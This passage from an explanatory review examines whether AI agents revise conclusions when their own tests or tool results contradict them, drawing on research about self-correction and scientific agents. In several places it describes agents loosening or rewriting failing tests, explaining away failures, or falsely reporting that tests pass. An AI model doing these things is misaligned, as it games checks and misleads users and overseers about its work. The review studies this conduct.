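# Whether AI agents revise conclusions when their own checks contradict them

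## What it means for an agent to revise a conclusion

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes a closing message instead. People use agents to repair software, search through documents, analyse data and operate laboratory instruments. In all of these tasks, agents reach conclusions as they work (this function causes the crash, this solution contains lead), and later results sometimes contradict them. Researchers disagree about what agents do then, and about which step fails when agents respond wrongly.

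The harness, called the "scaffold" in some papers, is the program around the model. It formats the prompts, runs the tools and decides when the loop ends. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a final message or with a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The agent's trajectory, or "trace" in some papers, is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, in order.

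Suppose an online shop charges too much whenever a customer uses a $10 discount code. A coding agent reads the checkout code and finds that it adds the 20% tax before subtracting the discount, so a $100 order comes to $110 instead of $108. The agent swaps the two steps and writes that the bug is fixed. Then it runs a short test program, which places a discounted order and compares the total with $108, and the test fails.

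The test is a check, meaning any action whose result could show that the agent's conclusion is wrong. It is also a self-test because the agent runs it on its own work, whereas researchers usually grade the finished code with separate tests hidden from the agent. The failure is contrary evidence only if it is less likely when the fix works than when it does not. Words like "believes" and "notices" are shorthand throughout this literature. An agent's conclusion is what it writes down or builds on, and researchers infer the rest from the trajectory or question the model about it.

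### What the agent can do next

The agent can miss the test failure and go on to update the documentation without mentioning it. Or it can write that one test is failing and then update the documentation anyway. It leaves the fix unchanged in both cases, but in the second a person reading the trajectory can see that the agent noticed the failure.

Explaining away means mentioning the failure and giving a reason to disregard it. The agent may write that the test was already broken before it touched the code, or that the test is flaky, which *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) defines as occasionally failing, seemingly at random, with no change to the code. The reason may be a good one. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported flaky results in about 1.5% of all test runs at the company, but added that human developers sometimes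 dismissed a failure as flaky and later discovered that their code had caused it. Whether the agent's reason is an explanation or an excuse depends mostly on whether the agent tried to check it. For example, it could take a few seconds to run the test on the old code and see whether it failed there too.

A coding agent can also change the test, since it often has permission to edit the test files. It can replace the expected $108 with whatever its own code produces, loosen the comparison, or delete the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that loosened a test by replacing the requirement that a value equal 5 with one that almost any value satisfies. But tests contain mistakes too. *ExecCritic* (2026) includes a prompt telling an agent repairing a bug that the failing test is useful evidence but may be wrong or too specific. If the expected sum in the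 shop's test is wrong, correcting the test is the proper repair.

Finally, the agent can revise, which means changing its conclusion or plan because of the failure. In the shop example, it would withdraw the claim that the bug is fixed and go back to the code, where it might find that the checkout page uses a second copy of the calculation, which it never changed. A change counts as a revision only if the failure prompted it. An agent that later deletes the duplicate just to tidy the code has not revised anything, even if the deletion fixes the bug, so revisions are harder to count than they seem.

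Psychologists have drawn up similar lists for people. *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* gives Chinn and Brewer's seven responses to data that contradict a theory. A person can ignore the data, reject them, declare them outside the theory's scope, put them aside for later, reinterpret them, make a small change to the theory, or give the theory up. In six of the seven, the person keeps the theory. Potvin's longer list, which Research Outreach summarises, also includes being unaware of the contradiction and merely becoming less sure, both of which matter for agents. Chinn and Brewer's list does not include altering the measuring instrument, which an agent with write access to its own tests can do in a single step.

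### When a failed test should change a conclusion

Bayes' rule describes exactly how evidence should make an agent less sure of a conclusion. It calculates the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence from three numbers: the hypothesis's prior probability, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the probability of the evidence if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with medical screening, where a doctor wants to know how likely a disease is after a positive result and knows how often the test is positive in sick and in healthy patients. Working out how likely code is to be wrong after it fails a test is the same kind of problem.

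Say the agent is 90% sure of its fix. The test fails 5% of the time when the fix is right, and 80% of the time when the fix is wrong (a wrong fix sometimes gets this particular order right by luck). Picture 1,000 such fixes. Of these, 900 are right, and 45 of them fail the test anyway. The other 100 are wrong, and 80 of them fail. That makes 125 failures, and in 45 of them the fix is fine. In symbols:

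P(right | fail) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36

So one failure should lower the agent's confidence that the fix works from 90% to 36%. The agent does not yet know that the fix is wrong, but it can no longer tell the user that the bug is gone. There is a 36% chance that the failure is a false alarm, which makes that explanation worth checking but far too unlikely to assume without investigating.

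The effect of a second failure is easier to calculate with odds. The agent starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the fix. Each failure multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth. After one failure the odds are 9 to 16, or 36% as before. After two they are 9 to 256, or about 3%. A pass would have multiplied the starting odds by 0.95/0.20 and raised the agent's confidence only from 90% to 98%, because the agent already expected a pass.

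The 3% holds only if the second failure is independent of the first, which may not be true when the agent runs the same test again. A re-run is independent if the false alarms come from random glitches. But if they come from a mistake in the test, such as a wrong expected total, the re-run will fail again whether or not the fix is right, so the agent should stay at 36% and use a different test. Programmers also tend to trust a pass on a re-run too much. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* describes a common strategy of re-running a failed test and accepting the result if one re-run passes. With the numbers above, a failure followed by an independent pass leaves the agent 73% confident, well below where it started.

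A test might fail 80% of the time whether or not the fix works, perhaps because it needs a database that is usually offline. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the agent should be exactly as confident after the failure as it was before. Abandoning a working fix because of that test is as much a mistake as ignoring a failure from an informative one. Each row of the table starts from 90% confidence.

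| Fails when the fix is right | Fails when the fix is wrong | Confidence after one failure | After two independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 36% | 3% |
| 40% | 60% | 86% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The middle row is hard to grade because the failure is strictly evidence against the conclusion, yet the agent should keep the conclusion and hold it slightly less firmly. The right response also depends on starting confidence. An agent with good grounds for being 99.5% sure should still be 93% sure after failing the first test in the table. But Bayes' rule takes the starting figure as given, so it doesn't justify that 93% if the agent had no good reason to be 99.5% sure.

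Researchers can measure these error rates, as *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) did by running model-written test suites against a correct human implementation and against wrong ones. An agent in the middle of a task has to estimate them from what the test does and how it failed.

### From the result to the report

An agent has to get several steps right between a failed test and an honest final message. A score that records only whether the final code worked cannot show which step went wrong.

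An agent can revise a conclusion in response to evidence only if the evidence reaches it. A harness may cut a long output short and lose the line that names the failure. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents it, so a failure from early in the run may be lost. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), which concerns agents that run scientific simulations, asks whether any of the agent's own simulations printed the value it needed, whether the agent saw that value, and whether it then answered with it. If the value is in a file that the agent never opens, only the first condition is met.

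Next the agent has to notice the fault, and whether it does depends largely on what the fault looks like. In an explicit failure, the tool returns an error message. In a silent failure, it returns something well formed but wrong. Kraishan (2026) produces both on purpose in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. In one condition a tool call ends in a timeout error, and in another it succeeds but returns altered data, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Nothing flags the shifted number, so to catch it the agent must compare it with something else it knows, such as the size of the tank whose fuel level it has just read. For the shop, a silent failure would be a test program that loads an old copy of the code and prints that everything passed.

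After noticing a result, the agent has to judge what it means. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) have agents look for a hidden fault in simulated gene networks. They call an experiment discriminating if its outcome would differ depending on which fault is present. To use such an experiment, an agent has to work out what each hypothesis predicts and compare the predictions with the result. In the shop, the agent's own hypothesis predicts a total of $108.00, but if the page runs a second copy of the calculation, the total will still be $110.00. A failed test that shows $110.00 therefore points directly to the duplicate, while one that shows $108.01 suggests a rounding problem. The test also fails if the database is unreachable, but that failure has no bearing on either hypothesis. The prompt in *ExecCritic* includes the rule that an operational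 error is not evidence against the agent's patch.

A correct judgment still has to change what the agent does. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measure judgment and action separately by giving an agent a search tool that has stopped returning anything relevant. On a copy of the conversation that the agent never sees again, they ask whether the latest result was useful. On another copy, they ask how likely the agent is to succeed if it keeps searching and if it answers now. They then compare these answers with the agent's next action. Unlike a single failed test, this setting also requires the agent to combine small pieces of evidence, each of which it could reasonably overlook. One useless result is weak evidence that the tool has failed, because a reworded query might work, but a long run of them is strong evidence.

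The last step is the agent's closing message, which is all that many users read. Whether this message is honest is a separate question from whether the agent revised its conclusion. An agent that leaves its fix unchanged after one test fails can tell the user about the failure and say it could not find the cause, or it can falsely report that all tests pass.

Researchers can only infer these steps from an agent's trajectory. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sort the contrary evidence in failed runs by whether the agent used it, acknowledged it without acting on it, received it as input but never mentioned it, or never saw it. The third category is ambiguous because an agent that noticed a result but wrote nothing about it leaves the same trajectory as one that overlooked it.

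### Five views

Everything so far assumes that the agent receives new information. A model can also reread its answer and look for mistakes without running a test, searching or asking anyone. This is unaided self-correction, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They contrast it with outside feedback from people, other models or tools. A self-test counts as outside feedback, because running the code shows what total it produces. But the agent may have supplied the expected total itself, and if it has misunderstood the tax rule, it can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

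Huang and colleagues hold that models cannot reliably correct their reasoning without outside input. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, argue that outside evidence is not enough, because agents routinely ignore results they have gathered themselves. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the team, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even with clear evidence against it an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". Kraishan thinks agents respond well enough when a contradiction is plain, and that the trouble lies in failures that produce no error message. Zhang and colleagues find that agents' judgments are usually correct, and that the weak point is acting on them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, worry about the opposite fault,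 that models trust tool output too much and give up correct answers they had good reason to keep.

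## The view that models need outside feedback to correct themselves

In 2023 several research groups reported that models could improve their answers considerably by criticising them. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it for several rounds. In Reflexion, an early agent design by Shinn and colleagues, a model that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt.

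Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the use of answer keys rather than to the models' criticism. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on benchmarks where earlier studies had reported large improvements, including GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. In one version of the experiment, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer.

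| Percent correct | First answer | Reviews with the answer key | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose when the answer key was used and fell when it wasn't. Scores also fell without the key for two other models of the time. GPT-4-Turbo lost only about a point, while Llama 2 dropped from 62% to 36.5% on the maths problems. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options often look plausible, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

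The answer key helps because it limits review to wrong answers, so the model never changes a right one. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's written reviews raised its score from 75.8% to 89.7%. Picking at random among the untried options would fix half of its mistakes in two rounds, raising the score to 87.9%.

Self-Refine had a different problem, in that its review prompt explained one task better than its original prompt did. The task was to write text containing a long list of given words, and Madaan and colleagues reported that reviews raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and reviews lowered the score to 75.1. Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple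 majority vote scored 88.2%.

### When a second look pays

Whether a review helps depends on three numbers: the initial accuracy A, the share r of wrong answers that the review repairs, and the share h of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × r − A × h

In Zhang's data, the small model Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 17.4% of GSM8K problems right. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones, raising its accuracy by 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 points, because it has many more right answers to spoil. To break even, it would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

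*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to many rounds. If r and h stay constant, accuracy moves towards r/(r + h) regardless of where it started. For the Llama rates that limit is about 65%, so repeated reviews would raise accuracy that started below 65% and lower accuracy that started above it. With an answer key, h is zero and the limit is 100% for any model with r above zero. The paper's predicted curves closely match the accuracy measured over five rounds of real reviews.

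A coding agent can use tests as an imperfect answer key. It can leave code that passes alone, which keeps h low, and focus its effort on code that fails. An agent that only rereads its work has to judge for itself what to keep and what to fix.

Li (2026) goes further in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, arguing that stronger models are worse at repairing their own mistakes because their remaining mistakes are more fundamental. DeepSeek's chat model repaired 5 of 30 errors and GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168, but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence is thin. The formula already explains why strong models gain little from self-correction, without assuming that they are worse at reviewing their work.

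### Neutral prompts and planted errors

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed failed self-correction on the wording of the review prompts. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When a prompt then tells it to find problems with the answer, it points out that snakes also live elsewhere and switches to "tropical forest". When a neutral prompt asks it to verify the answer, it keeps "field". They also recommend setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of each word.

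With neutral wording and zero temperature, reviews raised average accuracy for all four models, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. With the older prompts, reviews had lowered accuracy by 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 11.7 for Llama 3.1. So neutral wording prevents most of the loss but produces few corrections. Temperature probably matters less than wording, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy.

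A second reply came from experiments in which nobody asks the model to review its work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the opening of a maths solution, had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication, and then let the first model continue as if it had written the altered text. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, still reached the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 96% when left undisturbed. Two ordinary models with about 70 billion parameters fell from around 95% to a little over 40%, and three smaller ones from around 90% to around 10%.

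Even 40% is more than Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, but planted errors are often easy to catch. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered solution uses 1.5, and Llama 3.3 identifies the discrepancy and corrects it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may make recovery artificially simple. When a model misreads a problem by itself, its working may be consistent with the misreading and so show no sign of the error.

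### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to fix them. It presents the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds, "The answer is 3." In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the model must continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3." The error is worded identically in both versions, and only the label marking the speaker changes. Besides trivial questions like this one, the benchmark includes GSM8K solutions with planted mistakes and harder maths solutions with real mistakes made by other models.

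Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of corrections that disappear when the error moves into the model's own text:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

A model has a blind spot of 75% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the mistake and 20% of the time when the mistake is in its own text. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger commercial model.

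A model that corrects an error for a user must know enough to correct it. Tsui concludes that the model has the ability but that it is not activated. In support of this, adding "Wait" after the error, with no other hint, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off went from 4.5% correct to 79.3%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The examples that developers use to train ordinary chat models are mostly polished answers, and the typical example contains no "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections shrank its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths. In two small models, Tsui also found a consistent difference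 between the internal states in the own-error and user-error conditions. Shifting a model's state towards the user-error condition made it correct more of its own errors. "Wait" hardly moves the state in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

There are two reasons not to take the headline figures as a refutation of Huang and colleagues. First, the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it cannot show how many right answers adding "Wait" would overturn. Adding the word only to wrong answers would again require the answer key. Second, the 64.5% comes from planted errors rather than the models' own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the mistakes a model could have caught, since the rest might reflect missing knowledge or another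 cause. Still, moving the text to a user's message helped far less with real errors than the results for planted errors would suggest.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes giving finished work to a new session of the same model, so that the model reviews it as outside text. This can catch only the mistakes the model is able to recognize in outside text. Agents already work partly this way, because an agent's claim that a bug is fixed appears in its trajectory as its own text, while the failing test result comes from a tool.

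In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and use a matrix to describe how the disturbance changes with each word. It grows if the matrix's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is above 1, and fades if ρ is below 1. Their first theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. Their second is that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its strength κ, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

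The theory has serious faults. It implies that any word with any effect should work, because whenever there is a blind spot, ρ is at least 1 and the threshold is zero or negative. Tsui found, however, that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait". The proof of the second theorem also reaches the opposite of the inequality the theorem states, with κ below the threshold. And the theory treats the model's own error as an internal disturbance but a user's error as ordinary input, whereas in Tsui's experiment both are ordinary text with different labels. The training-data explanation is much better supported, because changing the data changed the behaviour.

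### Whether reasoning models changed the picture

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than they corrected a user's. Their written reasoning is full of phrases like "wait, let me check that". This looks like the ability to self-correct that Huang and colleagues could not find, but whether it is depends on how often the checking changes anything.

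In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every point where a solution reached a possible final answer. They call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer they had started from, and the share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly under 2%. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

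The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer. A better measure is how many wrong first answers it repairs. If 75% of first answers are right and reflection adds 3 points, it has repaired a net 12% of the mistakes, which is still low for so much text. Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones, where mistakes are more common. When they trained two ordinary models on solutions with more reflections, accuracy rose by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

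These counts start only once a model has a complete answer, so they leave out mistakes it catches before then. Silver and colleagues planted mistakes of this earlier kind, which may be why R1 recovered from them so well. A reasoning model can be good at catching a misplaced decimal point and still be unlikely to abandon an answer it has already reached.

Smaller reasoning models often fail to recover even from early errors. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at competition problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. When the first stage of its reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, its final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Harder problems might cause both the bad starts and the wrong final answers, so they ran a more controlled test. They took correct solutions, changed only the resulting number, by 1 or by 10, and gave them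 to the model as the start of its own reasoning. A version of R1 with 7 billion parameters answered correctly 94.8% of the time after an unaltered start and 28.5% after an altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

Models that recognise bad reasoning do not always recover from it either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, showed smaller versions of R1 a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question. Most of the models correctly said, when asked, that the passage did not address the problem at hand. But when the researchers put the same passage at the start of a model's own reasoning, the model tended to carry on with the unrelated question. The models were much worse at recognising a wrong solution to the right question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped a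 great deal, but the models still did worse than when they started from scratch.

### How long first answers last

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and after the last change it wrote another 760 tokens (word fragments) on average. When the task was to choose which tool to call, as agents constantly do, the answer hardly ever changed.

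*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a related test in which removing all the written reasoning changed the final answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the models did not need their written reasoning, but replacing it with a misleading version changed more than half of every model's answers.

Neither experiment shows that models keep their mistakes, because a stable answer may be right. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) look at wrong answers separately. They had two Qwen models answer questions immediately and then again with full reasoning. Between 26% and 62% of the wrong immediate answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the benchmark. Reasoning therefore changes many wrong first answers, though not always to the right one. When most of 20 independent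 attempts at a question were wrong, the wrong attempts tended to give the same answer, so a majority vote would not have helped.

Shen and Yao also let Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and a different one from the end. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly in fewer than 7% of cases. Their remedy is a form of outside feedback. When the two answers differ, three other models solve the question without seeing either, and their answers determine the final answer. This method beat ordinary reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons. However, the base models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters and one of the three other models had 70 billion, so part of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from getting a second opinion.

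### Where unaided review works

Zhang's results for 29 open models are mixed. A second look lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. These included 20 of the 28 combinations with yes-or-no questions about a text, and 19 of the 54 with maths or inferring causes from correlations. Zhang warns that the surviving records are incomplete and that length limits cut some of the reasoning short, so these counts are approximate.

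According to *Cross-Context Review*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that seemed suitable and gave them to newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The clearest success was on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. One review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini's from 97% to 100%. Across all five models, reviews changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles.

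Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved from 11% to 13.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, but it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to replace, and the pattern looks more like guessing again than correction. In the word game Codenames, it changed 99% of its clues on review and scored lower.

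The satisfiability result suggests a narrower version of Huang and colleagues' view. Substituting values into a formula counts as a check because the result can contradict the answer, however the model arrived at it. The model can do this without a tool, as long as it can carry out the procedure reliably in writing. In the shop example, the coding agent could similarly work through its repaired code line by line for a $100 order, subtracting $10 and then adding 20% to get $108. This would expose an arithmetic mistake, but it would not reveal that the checkout page runs a second copy of the calculation. The agent can learn that only by running the page or searching the rest of the code.

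Models also sometimes keep their first answer after receiving new information that should change it. *DERELAB* (2026) includes tests of default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception turns up, such as assuming a bird can fly until learning that it is a penguin. In conversations where the right answer changed partway through, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48% of the time. On a separate set of problems about inherited properties, GPT-5.1 did so only 5% of the time.

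## The view that agents ignore even the evidence they gather

The models that Huang and colleagues tested had no new information when they reviewed their answers, whereas agents can run experiments and read the results. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that this often doesn't help, because agents collect results and then don't use them. They base this on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science, reported in April 2026.

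The runs took place in Corral, a framework the team built that gives an agent a task and tools, then scores its answer. Four of the eight areas consist mainly of workflow tasks, where the agent carries out a known kind of procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a real atomic force microscope. Three are hypothesis-driven: the agent has to work out something hidden, such as a molecule's structure or a resistor network's layout. The eighth is planning how to synthesise a chemical within a budget.

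The team tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran each model in two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next tool call in a single piece of text, which the harness parses. In the second harness, which uses structured tool calling, the model requests tools in a fixed format and is not prompted to explain its reasoning. Both harnesses stop the agent after 20 to 40 calls to the model.

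### Identifying the metals in a solution

In one of the hypothesis-driven tasks, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution. It can look up the possible ions and the available reagents, mix solutions, measure acidity, filter out solids, heat a sample, or hold it in a flame and note the colour. A program calculates the result of each mixture from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited and a flame test uses a millilitre, so the agent can't try everything. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react in similar ways.

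Suppose the agent adds hydrochloric acid and a white solid forms, which silver and lead can both cause. The agent guesses silver and adds ammonia, which would dissolve silver chloride, but the solid doesn't dissolve. This is strong evidence against silver. The agent should now consider lead, which it can test for by heating a fresh portion, because lead chloride dissolves in hot water.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ReAct harness solved 60% of the easiest ion problems and 28% of the hardest. GPT-4o solved 6% and none.

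### How a run becomes a graph

Scores like these do not show how an agent used its results, so the team also turned runs into graphs. The team annotated 619 runs this way, according to Science News. All of them used the ReAct harness, because structured tool calling leaves little written reasoning to annotate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated each trajectory in two passes. It first labelled parts of the trajectory as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments. A judgment is an interpretation of a result, and a commitment is an answer that the agent has settled on without enough support and won't revise. The model then drew arrows between these parts to show which hypothesis a test addresses, which result it produced, what that result supports or contradicts, and when one hypothesis replaces another (an update). Human experts who checked a sample of 25 runs agreed with 95.7% of the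 annotations.

A program then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. If an agent switches from silver to lead after the ammonia test, its graph contains a hypothesis, a test, a result that contradicts the hypothesis and an update to a new one. Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern refutation-driven belief revision. If the agent never uses the observation that the solid did not dissolve, no arrow leads from that result to any later judgment or hypothesis, and the run counts as a case of ignored evidence.

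Across the three models, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and made a claim they never tested in 53%. They never updated a hypothesis in 71% of runs, and they revised one after a refutation in 26%. The models differed a good deal:

| Percent of runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored at least one result | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Made at least one untested claim | 48 | 44 | 72 |
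| Never updated a hypothesis | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revised after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The clearest failure among the team's published examples comes from a task to identify a molecule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had six hydrogen atoms in a signal where the measured spectrum had three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then explained away the mismatch by saying that simulations can have errors, and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. This is a bad reason because a simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens in it follows directly from the proposed structure.

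In another example, GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and mistook a folder for the file that describes the forces between atoms. The simulation failed several times. The agent attributed a later failure to heating the material too quickly and never rechecked its initial assumption about the folder.

### What the percentages count

The 68% is easy to misread. It is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least one result, so a run in which it used 19 results and overlooked one counts the same as a run in which it overlooked all 20. If an agent ignores each result independently with probability p, the chance that it ignores at least one of n results is

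1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance that a run ignores at least one result is 40% with 10 results, 64% with 20 and 87% with 40. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with agents that use about 19 of every 20 results. Run length may also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, has the worst figure for ignored evidence, since it tends to make more tool calls than the others.

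The ignored result also need not be contrary evidence. The annotation rules count every message from a tool as evidence, apparently including confirmation that a file was saved. Agents have no reason to mention many such messages again. This would fit the study's odd finding that agents ignored evidence in 82% of workflow runs but only 60% of hypothesis-driven ones, even though they often did very well on workflow tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved all the main tasks on building catalyst surfaces in both harnesses.

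Even the team's main example of ignored evidence is less clear than it looks. An agent obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one. It mentioned the list twice and said it would focus on the molecules with a methyl ester group, although the team describes it as never consulting the list. The agent then simulated a compound that could not have been on the list because it had two carbon atoms too few. It used the evidence carelessly, which is a different fault from overlooking it.

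The figures on revision have a similar problem with their denominator. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to update, but its run still counts toward the 71%. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time", which sounds as if they did so in 26% of the cases where they met a contradiction.

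The last two rows of the table allow a rough estimate of that share. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% of runs contained a revision after a refutation and 23% contained a contradiction left unresolved. Some runs may have contained both, so among runs with either, at least 41/(41 + 23), or 64%, included a revision. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. The annotator needed explicit text to record a contradiction, so these estimates mostly leave out unstated ones. Even so, they don't fit well with Krishnan's remark that agents refuse to change course when the evidence is clear, because agents in this study often revised their conclusions, though not always.

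The text and table in the paper's appendix also give different rates of revision after a refutation. The text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while the table gives 41% and 21%. The table is more likely to be right, because its three columns average close to the 26% in the abstract.

### Whether the model is the cause

Ríos-García and colleagues think these habits belong to the model and that better harnesses alone won't remove them. Their first argument is statistical. They wrote multiple-choice questions for each area of science, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning, and estimated each model's ability from its answers. The formula comes from educational testing:

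P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

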